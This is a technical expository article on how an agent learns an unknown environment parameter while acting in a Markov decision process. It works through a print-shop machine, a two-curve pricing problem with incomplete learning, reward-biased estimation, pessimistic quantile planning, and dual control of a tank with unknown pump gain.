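# Learning an Unknown Parameter of the Environment While Acting in a Markov Decision Process

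## The problem: choosing actions when the rules depend on an unknown number

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step, an agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it is now also used in ecology, economics, health care, engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

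If the agent knows all the probabilities, it can calculate the best behaviour. Often it knows the form of the rules but not one or a few of the numbers in them, such as how often a machine fails or how sharply customers react to a price. Each action then earns reward and may also reveal something about the missing numbers, but the action that earns the most doesn't always reveal the most. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, studied this conflict around 1960 under the name dual control, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces its field's beginnings to that work. Computer scientists usually call this conflict the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

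### A print shop with a rented machine

Suppose a print shop rents a machine that is in one of two states each morning, working or broken. When the machine works, the shop has two actions. It can run the machine, which earns 100 that day, or print by hand, which earns 70 and leaves the machine untouched. Running the machine sometimes breaks it at closing time. The rental contract then requires a repair the next day, which costs 60 and stops all printing. The machine works again the following morning.

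The reward is the day's money. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "run the machine whenever it works". The horizon is the number of days that count, here the length of the lease. For long or open-ended horizons, theorists often add a discount factor γ, slightly below one, and multiply a reward t days away by γᵗ. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which the driver gets a reward of one at the finish and nothing before it, so discounting is the only reason to hurry.

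Let θ be the chance that a run breaks the machine. A run earns 30 more than hand work today but, with probability θ, costs 130 tomorrow (60 for the repair and 70 in lost hand work). On average, then, a run earns 30 − 130θ more than a day of hand work. That is 17 more if θ = 0.1 and 9 less if θ = 0.3. The two options break even near θ = 0.23.

### Learning the number from what happens

The probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s is p_θ(s′ | s, a), where θ is the parameter. Each possible value of θ gives one complete MDP, or model. In *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Gopalan and Mannor (2015) assume that the agent knows the states, the actions, the rewards and the whole family of models, but not the true value θ*. That value stays constant, so old observations remain valid evidence about it.

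The agent starts with a prior, a probability b(θ) for each model. Now it takes action a in state s and lands in s′. Before the move, the probability that θ was the true value and that s′ would follow was b(θ) · p_θ(s′ | s, a). The choice of a needs no correction of its own, because the agent made it from what it had already seen, without access to θ. Dividing by the total over all models gives Bayes' rule:

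b′(θ) = b(θ) · p_θ(s′ | s, a) / Σ_φ b(φ) · p_φ(s′ | s, a)

The new probabilities b′ are the posterior, and they serve as the prior for the next step. A belief is the set of probabilities the agent holds at a given moment. The rule is still standard. For example, *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), on assisting users with limited reasoning ability, uses it to update a belief about a hidden model.

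Say the shop knows that θ is either 0.1 or 0.3 and thinks each equally likely. If the first run breaks the machine, the belief in 0.3 rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. If the machine survives, the belief falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45), or about 0.44. Failures are rarer than successes under both values of θ, and one failure moves the belief much further than one success.

Longer records are easier to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two beliefs. A failure triples the odds in favour of 0.3, which adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the log-odds. A success multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, which subtracts about 0.25. If 0.3 is the true rate, the average change per run is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or roughly 0.15. Twenty runs add about 3 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1.

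This average has a name, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). For a true distribution p and a rival q it is

KL(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the average evidence, in units of log-odds, that one observation gives for the true model against the rival. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its value generally changes if the true model and the rival are swapped. If the machine's true rate is 0.1, each run gives only about 0.12, and the shop needs about 26 runs to reach the same odds.

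These are averages, and short records can differ widely from them. A machine with a true failure rate of 0.3 has about a one-in-nine chance of breaking three times or fewer in twenty runs, and such a record points towards 0.1. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) separates ignorance about the parameter, which data can reduce, from noise in the environment itself, which data cannot reduce. Even a shop that knows the exact failure rate cannot predict whether today's run will break the machine.

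An action is informative if its outcome probabilities differ between models, which makes the KL divergence between them positive. Running the machine is informative, but hand work and repairs are not, because their outcomes don't depend on θ. A policy mixes both kinds of action, and Gopalan and Mannor measure the evidence it gathers by weighting the KL divergence in each state by the share of time the policy spends there. If the true rate is 0.3 and the shop always runs the machine when it can, the machine is working on ten days out of thirteen, and the shop gathers about 0.12 of log-odds per day. If the weighted sum is zero for some rival model, following that policy will never distinguish the rival from the true model.

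### The agent makes its own data

The shop has no test records from the manufacturer, so it has to estimate the machine's failure rate from its own record. It adds a line to that record only on days when it runs the machine, and it decides whether to run the machine by looking at the record so far. A statistician working from the manufacturer's test records would instead have a fixed set of data.

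In 1974, Petr Mandl gave one condition under which this is harmless, which *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes. When an agent always acts on its maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable, the estimate converges to the truth if every action in every state helps distinguish between every pair of models. The print shop fails this strong condition because of hand work, and Mete and colleagues note that any problem with a real conflict between exploring and exploiting fails it too.

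Without Mandl's condition, the guarantee is weaker. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, proved that with finitely many candidate values the estimate still converges, but its limit is only guaranteed to predict correctly for the actions the agent ends up taking. It may be wrong about the other actions, and the agent will collect no data that correct it. For example, if a shop has switched to hand work, an estimate of 0.3 will fit all the data it collects from then on, whether or not the machine is good.

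### Counting the loss

To compare ways of learning, researchers measure regret: the reward lost, summed over time, compared with an agent that knew θ* from the start. Mete and colleagues write it as

Regret(T) = T · J*(θ*) − E[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T ]

where J*(θ*) is the highest long-run average reward per step in the true model, r_t is the reward at step t, and E denotes the expected value. For the print shop, J* is about 85.5 a day if the rate is 0.1 and 70 if it is 0.3.

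How regret grows usually matters more than its size on any given day. If the machine is good and the shop prints by hand for the whole lease, the shop's regret grows linearly, by about 15.5 a day. If the machine is bad and the shop runs it twenty times before giving up on it for good, regret reaches about 180 and stops growing.

Logarithmic growth falls between these. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and there is no changing state. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that the best achievable regret in this problem grows as a constant times log T. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles log T, so an agent with this regret loses less and less per step.

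### The belief as part of the state

The agent in these problems observes everything except θ. It therefore faces a special case of a partially observable MDP, a model in which part of the state is hidden. The full state is the pair (s, θ), where the agent observes s and θ never changes.

There is a standard way to turn such a problem back into an ordinary MDP. The belief b sums up everything in the past that bears on θ, and the agent always knows its own belief. So let the pair (s, b) be the state. The result is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which *VariBAD* (2019) credits to Martin in 1967 and to Duff and Barto in 2002. The best achievable expected reward from each pair, V(s, b), satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

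V(s, b) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ p_b(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b′) ]

Here p_b(s′ | s, a) is the average of p_θ(s′ | s, a) over the models, weighted by the belief, and b′ is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after the move to s′. The equation for an MDP with known rules is the same except that it has no b. When the rules are unknown, an agent looking ahead also works out what it will believe later.

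If the shop considers the two rates equally likely, a run breaks the machine with probability 0.2, which raises the shop's belief in the high rate to 0.75. With probability 0.8 the machine keeps working, and the belief falls to 0.44. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible beliefs average 0.5, the same as the current belief. This must be so, because an agent that expected its belief to move in a particular direction should already have changed it. Information still has value because the shop would act differently if it knew the rate was high than if it knew it was low. If it had to commit now, it would run the machine for the whole lease and expect to average about 74 a day, compared with nearly 78 if it learned the true rate first.

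If the first run breaks the machine, the shop's average failure rate is now 0.25, which is above the break-even point. After the repair, another run would earn an expected 2.5 less than hand work, but it would also give the shop another observation. There is still a one-in-four chance that the machine is a good one, which would be worth an extra 15 a day for the rest of the lease. The shop can decide whether to run it again by solving the Bellman equation, with no separate reward for exploring. The longer the lease, the stronger the case for another run. *VariBAD* describes such an agent as reducing its uncertainty "only insofar as doing so helps maximise expected return". Caron and colleagues deliberately depart from this by adding a reward for information to their version of the model.

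With two models, the belief is a single number, and a computer can tabulate V. If every transition probability is a separate unknown, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports that up to |S|^t pairs of state and belief are reachable after t steps, where |S| is the number of states. Five states and ten steps give almost ten million pairs. Computing V exactly is then so hard that many approximations have been developed. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a simple one that holds the belief fixed during planning and solves the ordinary MDP with averaged probabilities. A shop that planned this way would stop using the machine after that first failure, because planning with a fixed belief gives no value to learning.

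### Four ways to choose

Certainty equivalence means acting as if the current best estimate of the parameter were correct. The idea is old but still relevant. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) compare it to how deep-learning agents such as DreamerV3 fit a model to past experience and then train a policy inside that model.

Optimism means acting on the most favourable model still consistent with the data. The agent then either collects a high reward or gets evidence that the model is wrong.

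Under Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that model for a while, then draws again. A shop that believes there is a one in four chance that its machine is good would run it after about a quarter of the draws.

A Bayes-optimal policy takes the maximising action in the Bellman equation above. No policy has a higher expected reward under the prior, but for most problems nobody can compute a Bayes-optimal policy exactly.

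### One unknown or thousands

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a separate unknown distribution for every state and action, which Gopalan and Mannor call the canonical parameterization. An environment with a thousand states and ten actions then has ten thousand unknown distributions, and the agent learns nothing about one by sampling another. *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (Ok, Proutiere and Tranos, 2018) shows that without known structure, the lowest regret any reliable algorithm can reach typically grows as S · A · log T, with S states and A actions, because the agent has to test each inferior action in each state separately.

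A shared parameter can reduce how much there is to learn. Suppose the shop prints forty kinds of job. If each has its own failure rate, the shop has forty rates to learn. But if one worn bearing sets all forty rates, a run of posters also gives evidence about the failure rate for business cards. Ok and colleagues prove a related result for environments in which similar states and actions have similar effects. The regret bound no longer has to grow with the number of states and actions.

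Having few unknowns does not guarantee fast learning. *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* (2021) proves that, with finitely many candidate models, the posterior concentrates on the true one exponentially fast and regret grows only as log T. But the proof assumes that the KL divergence between any two models is at least some fixed amount at every step, whatever the agent has done before. The print shop has a single unknown with two possible values, yet every day of hand work breaks that assumption.

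How this affects learning depends on which value is true. Ok and colleagues call a rival model confusing if it matches the true model on every optimal action but has a different best policy. If the shop's rate is 0.1, the best action is to run the machine, and every run gives evidence about the rate, so there is no confusing rival. If the rate is 0.3, the best action is hand work, and the 0.1 model is a confusing rival because it predicts the results of hand work perfectly. Their reasoning implies that a shop that wants low regret in both cases must then run the machine about log T / 0.15 times over T days, losing 9 each time.

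So the size of the parameter limits how much there is to learn, while the reward an agent gives up to learn it depends on which states and actions provide evidence about it. When do the actions an agent would choose for their reward also reveal the parameter, and how much reward must it give up to learn the parameter when they do not?

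## A seller with two possible demand curves: how the best-looking action can stop all learning

A seller offers one product to a stream of customers and names a price p to each of them. The customer buys or leaves, and the seller observes nothing else. Each customer arrives under the same conditions as the last, so this is an MDP with a single state. The chance of a sale is

0.5 − b(p − 1)

where the unknown parameter b sets how sharply demand falls as the price rises. The seller knows that b is either 0.3 or 0.7 and thinks each equally likely. Making the product costs nothing, so revenue is profit.

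Averaging over the two curves gives a sale chance of 0.5 − 0.5(p − 1), and multiplying by the price gives an expected revenue of p − 0.5p² per customer. This is highest at a price of 1, where it equals 0.50. At that price the term containing b is zero, so both curves give a sale chance of 0.5. Neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief that the curves are equally likely, so the seller charges every later customer the same price and never learns which curve is correct.

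| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best price | 1.33 | 0.86 | |
| Revenue per customer at the best price | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.524 |
| Revenue per customer at a price of 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Chance of a sale at a price of 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Revenue per customer at a price of 1.2 | 0.528 | 0.432 | 0.480 |

A price of 1 is wrong under both curves. The seller loses about 6% of its possible revenue if b is 0.3 and about 3% if b is 0.7, and its regret grows linearly because it never learns which curve is true. It can't detect the mistake from its sales, because it expects half its customers to buy at that price and half of them do.

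### What it costs to find out

Suppose the seller charges 1.2 for a while. Expected revenue drops from 0.50 to 0.48 per customer, and the chance of a sale now differs between the curves: 0.44 if b is 0.3 and 0.36 if b is 0.7. The KL divergence between these sale chances is only about 0.013, so the seller needs roughly 225 customers to reach average odds of 20 to 1. About 99 of them buy if b is 0.3 and about 81 if b is 0.7, but the noise is large enough that the record still has about a one-in-nine chance of favouring the wrong curve.

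The experiment costs 225 × 0.02, or 4.5, which is what the seller normally earns from nine customers. Knowing the right curve is worth 0.024 per customer on average, so the experiment pays for itself after about 190 more customers. The actual cost depends on b. If b is 0.3, the seller gains even during the experiment, because the higher price earns slightly more than a price of 1 did. If b is 0.7, the experiment costs about 15.

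Experimenting with a smaller price change doesn't save the seller money. Moving the price p away from 1 costs 0.5(p − 1)² per customer, and for small moves each customer provides about 0.32(p − 1)² of evidence. Halving a small move cuts both to a quarter, so the seller needs four times as many customers and gives up about the same amount in total. A large move costs slightly less in total. At a price of 0.5, the seller gives up 0.125 per customer but needs only 25 to 30 customers, for a total of about 3.4.

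All this assumes that later customers count as much as the present one. If the seller discounts each successive customer by a factor of 0.95, perfect knowledge from the next customer onwards would be worth only about 0.45 today, so the seller would have little reason to spend several times that on evidence.

Economists found that this can happen even to a seller who plans perfectly. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi trace the result to Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a seller choosing among finitely many prices may never learn the true demand, even under an optimal policy. In 1984, Andrew McLennan studied a problem with the same structure as the example here, with two linear demand curves and a continuous range of prices. He showed that, for some choices of the curves, the prices set by a discounting seller who follows the Bayes-optimal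 policy may converge to the one where the curves cross. He called this incomplete learning. David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer extended the analysis to fairly general sets of actions in "Controlling a stochastic process with unknown parameters" (1988).

A Bayes-optimal policy accounts for the value of learning the true parameter, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it. The seller who charges 1 because that price earns the most from the next customer ignores that value, and will keep charging 1 however long the horizon.

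### Other starting beliefs lead to the same place

The example needs a belief of exactly one half. At any other belief the best price is not 1, and sales carry information. Harrison and colleagues studied what happens from those other beliefs. They had consumer credit in mind, where a lender quotes terms to one applicant after another. Firms that set such prices commonly estimate demand, charge the best price for the estimate, and repeat. Harrison and colleagues analyse a version called the "myopic Bayesian policy", which always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer under the current belief. They use "uninformative price" for the price where the demand curves cross, and "confounding belief" for the belief that makes this price look best.

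Suppose the seller starts with a 30% belief that b is 0.3, so it sets a price of about 0.93. If the first customers' decisions raise that belief towards 50%, the price rises towards 1, the chances of a sale under the two curves get closer, and each further customer changes the belief less. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear curves the belief can approach the confounding value but never cross it.

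If b is 0.3, the seller's belief in that value cannot fall to zero, because evidence doesn't accumulate against a true model indefinitely. The belief cannot rise above 50% either, so it settles there and the seller never learns b. If b is 0.7, the belief in 0.3 ends at either zero or 50%. Averaged over both possible values of b, the expected belief stays at its starting value of 30%, so 30% must equal 50% times the chance of getting stuck. That chance is therefore 60% overall. The seller is certain to get stuck if b is 0.3 and has about a 43% chance of getting stuck if b is 0.7.

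Harrison and colleagues simulated 10,000 sales sequences using demand curves with slopes of 0.3 and 0.9, which again cross at a price of 1. The seller initially considered the two curves equally likely. After 250 customers, the seller had lost on average as much revenue as 14.5 customers would bring in at the ideal price. After 500, the loss had reached 27.4 customers' worth and showed no sign of slowing.

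Whether the myopic policy stops learning depends on the shape of the curves. In Harrison and colleagues' other example, two S-shaped (logit) curves cross at a price of 0.95, and expected revenue has two peaks, one at a low price and one at a high price. As the belief passes 0.54, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price. The same myopic policy then learns exponentially fast, and its loss levels off at about four customers' revenue. Harrison and colleagues report that such cases were the exception in their numerical trials.

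### Two repairs and what they achieve

Both repairs change the myopic policy as little as possible. The constrained version never charges a price within a fixed distance of the uninformative one. The adaptive version charges the myopic price unless the belief is close to the confounding value, when it charges a fixed test price until the belief has moved away.

In the linear example, with prices allowed between 0.5 and 1.5, the constrained seller loses about 7 customers' revenue in total if it keeps its price at least 0.2 away from the uninformative price, and about 40 if it keeps only 0.05 away. The best adaptive seller loses 4.1 over 2,000 customers, using the lowest allowed price, 0.5, as its test. That fits the arithmetic above, where extreme prices gave the most evidence per unit of revenue lost. When Harrison and colleagues set the test price to 1, where the experiment revealed nothing,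 the loss was between 113 and 144.

Both repairs also provably keep the total loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. By contrast, regret in the print shop with a bad machine grew logarithmically, because the best action there revealed nothing. The seller's best price is 1.33 or 0.86, depending on which curve is true, and the curves differ at both prices. At 1.33, the chance of a sale is 0.40 under one curve and 0.27 under the other. The seller therefore keeps learning while charging the price that looks best, and gives up money for evidence only while its belief is near the middle.

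These repairs depend on knowing in advance where the curves cross. Harrison and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the constrained version beyond two candidate curves. For the adaptive version, they suggest a more general rule of experimenting whenever learning slows down.

### Point estimates and many states

A seller that uses certainty equivalence picks whichever curve makes its data most probable and charges that curve's best price, 1.33 or 0.86. Both prices are informative, so with two candidates this cruder method keeps learning where averaging over the curves can stop it.

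It loses that protection when a third candidate, b = 0.5, is added, because the best price for that curve is 1. Suppose the seller starts with the estimate 0.3 and the first five customers refuse. Its estimates and prices are then as follows.

| Customer | Estimate of b before the offer | Price | Estimate after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
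| 4 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

From the sixth customer on, the seller charges 1. All three curves give the same chance of a sale at that price, so the ratios between their likelihoods stay fixed and the estimate never changes again. Five refusals like these have a probability of about 3.4% whether b is 0.3 or 0.7, which is not rare for a permanent mistake.

The theorem of Borkar and Varaiya covers this outcome for any finite number of states. If π_θ is the policy the agent follows when its estimate is θ, the estimate settles on some value θ̂ that satisfies

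p_θ̂(s′ | s, π_θ̂(s)) = p_θ*(s′ | s, π_θ̂(s)) for all states s and s′

Both sides use the policy the agent actually follows. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification. In the table, b = 0.5 describes customers' behavior exactly when the price is 1, although it is wrong in general.

With many states, learning stops only if the two models match in every state under the policy in use. An uninformative action in one state does no lasting harm if the agent keeps returning to another state where its action distinguishes the models. Gimelfarb and Kim (2023) show this for a different learning rule in *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions*.

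Mandl's condition rules out the false match. In symbols, it is

θ ≠ φ implies p_θ(· | s, a) ≠ p_φ(· | s, a) for all s and a

For the seller, only the price of 1 violates Mandl's condition. Harrison and colleagues' constrained policy in effect restores the condition by excluding that price and those near it. With two curves, this loses no revenue in the long run, since 1 isn't the best price under either curve. If b could also be 0.5, the policy would exclude the best price for that case and permanently lose revenue. The print shop has the same problem, because it can't rule out hand work without giving up its best action when the machine is bad.

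### Favouring models that promise more

P. R. Kumar and A. Becker noticed in 1982 that the errors of such an agent all lie on one side. Let J(θ, π) be the long-run average reward of policy π in model θ, and let π be the best policy for the final estimate θ̂. Then

J*(θ̂) = J(θ̂, π) = J(θ*, π) ≤ J*(θ*)

The first equality holds because π is the best policy for θ̂. The second holds because the two models behave identically under π. The inequality holds because no policy earns more than the optimum in the true model. So the agent can settle on a model that underestimates the optimal reward, but never on one that overestimates it. An agent that overestimates the reward tries the policy that should earn it, gets less, and revises its estimate, whereas an agent that underestimates the reward never tries the policy that would reveal the error. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete et al.) uses this bias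 to argue that learning a model from experience is not enough without exploration.

Kumar and Becker's remedy pushes the estimate the other way. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) gives it as a term added to the log-likelihood, so that the agent picks the θ that maximises

log-likelihood of the data under θ + α(t) · J*(θ)

The weight α(t) must grow without limit, but more slowly than t. If two models make the same predictions under the agent's current policy, the gap between their log-likelihoods stops growing, and the reward term eventually outweighs it. If their predictions differ, the gap grows in proportion to t and eventually outweighs the reward term.

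A small bonus is enough to move the seller stuck at b = 0.5. After the five refusals, the log-likelihood of 0.5 is only 0.017 higher than that of 0.3, while expected revenue per customer is 0.033 higher under the curve with b = 0.3. Any α above about 0.5 therefore moves the estimate to 0.3 and the price to 1.33. If b is really 0.7, each customer at that price then adds about 0.039 to the log-odds against 0.3, and the bonus grows too slowly to offset this evidence.

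This method was an early form of optimism and needs no scheduled experiments. Kumar and Becker proved that the agent reaches the best long-run average reward, which allows regret to grow at any rate slower than T. Others later proved the same for many other kinds of system, and *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019) adapts the method to multi-armed bandits. For MDPs, Mete and colleagues proved in 2020 that a version which updates its policy at doubling intervals has regret of order log T. The bound contains the fifth power of the number of states, so it is weak in a large environment until T is enormous. In their simulations, though, the method beat both UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm, and a form of Thompson sampling.

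### Fixed pessimism makes the trap wider

An optimistic agent with little data may risk a lot on a wrong model. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, study agents that can be pessimistic instead. The agent evaluates an action by a quantile of its future value under the belief, rather than by the average. At a quantile of 0.1, it plans with a value that it thinks the true value has at least a 90% chance of matching or exceeding.

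A problem with two models, one good and one bad, shows what happens if the quantile stays low. A safe action gives a reward of c per step and reveals nothing about the model. A probe takes one step and gives no reward, but it leads to a different state in each model, so it reveals the model for certain. After the probe, the agent can return to earning c per step or make an irreversible choice, which yields 1 per step forever in the good model and 0 in the bad one.

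With c = 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and an agent that is 80% sure of the good model, the safe action is worth 5 in total. Probing first and then choosing correctly is worth 8.1 in the good model and 4.5 in the bad one, or about 7.4 on average. If the agent plans at the 0.1 quantile, however, it stays with the safe action. Because the bad model has a 20% chance, the agent values the irreversible choice at zero. It therefore expects to earn only the safe income after probing, so probing seems to waste a step. The safe action leaves the agent's belief at 80%, so it makes the same choice at every step.

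Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. They prove that if the good model is true, regret after T steps is exactly

T · (γ² − c) / (1 − γ)

or 3.1 per step with these numbers. They count the whole discounted future lost at each step, so the figure is larger than the loss in immediate reward, but the growth is linear either way.

The agent fails to probe partly because it plans with a fixed belief, which ignores that the probe will reveal the true model before the agent has to choose. With the same numbers, a Bayes-optimal agent probes once it gives the good model more than a 14% chance. An agent that averages over a fixed belief needs more than 62%, and the pessimist needs more than 90%. Pessimism therefore widens the range of beliefs at which the agent fails to probe, because it pushes the agent in the same direction as the bias that Kumar and Becker found.

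The same thing happens in their experiments with RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent starts at one end of a line of states, next to a tiny reward, and a large reward at the far end is hard to reach. With six states, the agent at the 0.1 quantile stayed near the start, while the agent at 0.5 reached the far end more often. With ten states, agents at quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly linearly. The 0.5 quantile is close to neutral, so removing the pessimism was not enough to get the agent away from the start in the ten-state version.

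Some pessimism does help when a mistake has serious consequences. In a grid world with a shortcut that usually led into a hole, all the quantile agents had lower regret than a version of Thompson sampling. The 0.3 quantile generally did better than 0.5, while 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3.

Song and colleagues therefore start the quantile low and raise it as data accumulate, fastest for the actions that the agent has tried least. They prove that regret, averaged over the prior, grows at most in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. In both RiverSwim and the grid world, this agent had lower regret than the version of Thompson sampling it was compared with. By the later stages the method is a form of optimism, because the agent judges its least-tried actions by the upper end of what its belief allows.

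## A control whose strength is unknown: computing the exact value of an experiment

The repaired seller runs an experiment when its belief gets stuck, but someone still has to choose the test price. In Feldbaum's theory of dual control, the size of the experiment follows from the problem itself. Feldbaum called control "dual" because one signal both steers a system and reveals how the system responds.

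Consider a tank whose water level should stay at a mark. The level is x above the mark, an operator turns a pump dial by u, and the next level is

x′ = x + b·u + noise

The unknown parameter b is the strength of the control, and it is negative if the dial is wired backwards. Each step has a cost of x², so the agent here minimises cost instead of maximising reward.

### Any push will do

Suppose there is no noise, the level is at x = 1, and b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. A push of u brings the level to 1 + u or 1 − u, so the expected cost of the next step is 1 + u², which is lowest at u = 0. An agent that minimises only the next cost therefore chooses u = 0 at every step, incurs a cost of 1 each time, and never learns the value of b.

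A push of 0.01 moves the level to 1.01 or 0.99. Either result reveals b, and the next push brings the level to exactly 0. The experiment adds 0.0001 to the expected cost of one step and removes all later costs. A push of 0.005 would also reveal b, at a lower expected cost. There is no best push, because halving any nonzero push lowers the expected cost slightly, but a push of zero reveals nothing about b. This problem disappears with noise, since the agent can't tell the effect of a tiny push from chance.

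### Caution, and how it can stop learning

Now let the noise have variance σ², and let the agent's belief about b be a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The expected cost of the next step is

(x + m·u)² + v·u² + σ²

The middle term is there because a bigger push makes the result depend more on the unknown b. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious control:

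u = −m·x / (m² + v)

Certainty equivalence ignores v and sets u = −x/m.

The move x′ − x is a noisy measurement of b·u. It adds u²/σ² to 1/v, the precision of the belief, so the new variance is

v′ = v·σ² / (σ² + u²·v)

The agent can work out how much a push will reduce its uncertainty before making it, because the reduction doesn't depend on where the level ends up. For x = m = v = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the choices compare as follows.

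| Control | u | Expected cost of the next step | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Cautious | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Certainty equivalence | −1 | 1.25 | 0.2 |

The certainty-equivalent control has the same expected loss on this step as applying no control, but the agent learns the most from it. The cautious control is half as large and leaves two and a half times as much variance in the agent's estimate of the control's strength.

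With more uncertainty, a cautious controller can nearly stop learning. If v is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the cautious control is about −0.01, and one step reduces the variance by less than 4%. The next control is almost as small. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) traces it to work by Masanao Aoki in 1967 and describes the limit of infinite variance, in which the controller never acts or learns.

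In the tank, turn-off at a finite variance is more often a long delay than a permanent stop. Noise makes the level wander, and the cautious control grows in proportion to x. Once the level drifts to x = 10, one push cuts the variance from 100 to about 20, but each step there incurs a loss of 100. If m is exactly 0, the cautious control is zero at every level and the agent never learns b.

### The price of a probe

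A probe is a push that the agent chooses partly for what it will reveal. The Bayes-adaptive equation puts a price on it by including the belief in the state. Let W_n(x, m, v) be the lowest expected cost over the next n steps. Then

W_n(x, m, v) = min_u E[ x′² + W_{n−1}(x′, m′, v′) ]

where m′ is the new mean of the belief, and W_0 is zero. With one step left, information has no further use. The cautious control is then optimal, and the expected cost is

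W_1(x, m, v) = σ² + x²·v / (m² + v)

With two steps left, the first push also determines v′, and so affects the second cost. For x = m = v = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the best first push is about −0.60, found by computing the expectation numerically. Compared with the cautious push of −0.50, it raises the expected cost of the first step by 0.02 and lowers that of the second by about 0.04.

The difference is larger when m = 0, where the cautious agent does nothing. The best first push is then about 0.40, in either direction. It raises the expected cost of the first step by 0.16 and lowers that of the second by 0.35, so the expected total falls from 2.75 to 2.56. Klenske and Hennig estimated the expected cost by sampling in their version of the problem and also found two minima, one on each side of zero.

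The value of a probe also depends on whether uncorrected errors shrink or grow. Bernhardsson (1989), in *Dual control of a first-order system with two possible gains*, numerically solved the Bellman equation for x′ = a·x + b·u + noise, where a is known and b has two possible values. When a is small, errors die out on their own, and the optimal controller never probed. For more unstable systems, it probed over a larger range of conditions.

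In the tank, probing matters mainly at the beginning. Once the agent knows b fairly well, it sets u close to −x/b. Noise keeps moving the level, so u² averages about σ²/b², and each correction adds about 1/b² to the precision. After t steps the variance is roughly b²/t and the expected extra cost, v·u², is roughly σ²/t. Regret therefore grows only as σ²·log T, even if the agent never experiments deliberately.

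Linear systems with more unknowns are harder. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) cites a lower bound on regret of order √T for an unknown linear system. One difficulty is the closed-loop identification problem that the seller faced. If a and b are both unknown and the agent always sets u = −k·x, it can learn only the combination a − b·k from its data.

### Why the exact calculation doesn't scale

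The formula for W_1 is short, but W_2 has no closed form because it averages a ratio in which x′ and m′ are both random. Computing W_3 requires W_2 at every level and belief that might follow, so the agent has to store W_2 as a table. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986) reports such a numerical solution for the same system as the tank, along with the numerical problems involved.

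Forty years later, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, computed a table for a simpler model, which has an unknown gain but no level that carries over between steps. They tried 401 controls for each pairing of 121 values of the mean with 81 of the variance, or nearly four million combinations per sweep. The optimal control was clearly larger than the certainty-equivalent one where the mean was close to zero and the variance was large, and nearly the same elsewhere.

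They also proved that repeated sweeps converge to the optimal cost, even though costs can grow without limit. The proof uses the fact that m² + v, the expected square of the parameter, stays the same on average whatever control the agent applies. With their discount factor of 0.5, each exact sweep at least halves the error, measured relative to 1 + m² + v. However, their model replaces normally distributed noise with a two-valued variable, and they leave open how much this changes the optimal policy.

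A normal belief about n unknown numbers has n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. That is two numbers for one unknown, nine for three and 65 for ten. With 100 grid points for each of these numbers, the table grows from 10⁴ entries to 10¹⁸ and then 10¹³⁰, not counting the state of the system.

### Looking a few steps ahead

One remedy is to solve a short problem exactly, take its first action and then solve it again from the new belief. Wang, Colin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, do this for a model in which the ideal input is −θ and a step's regret is the squared distance from it. The agent observes θ·u plus noise of variance 1. With two steps left, the best input minimises

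(u + m)² + v / (1 + v·u²)

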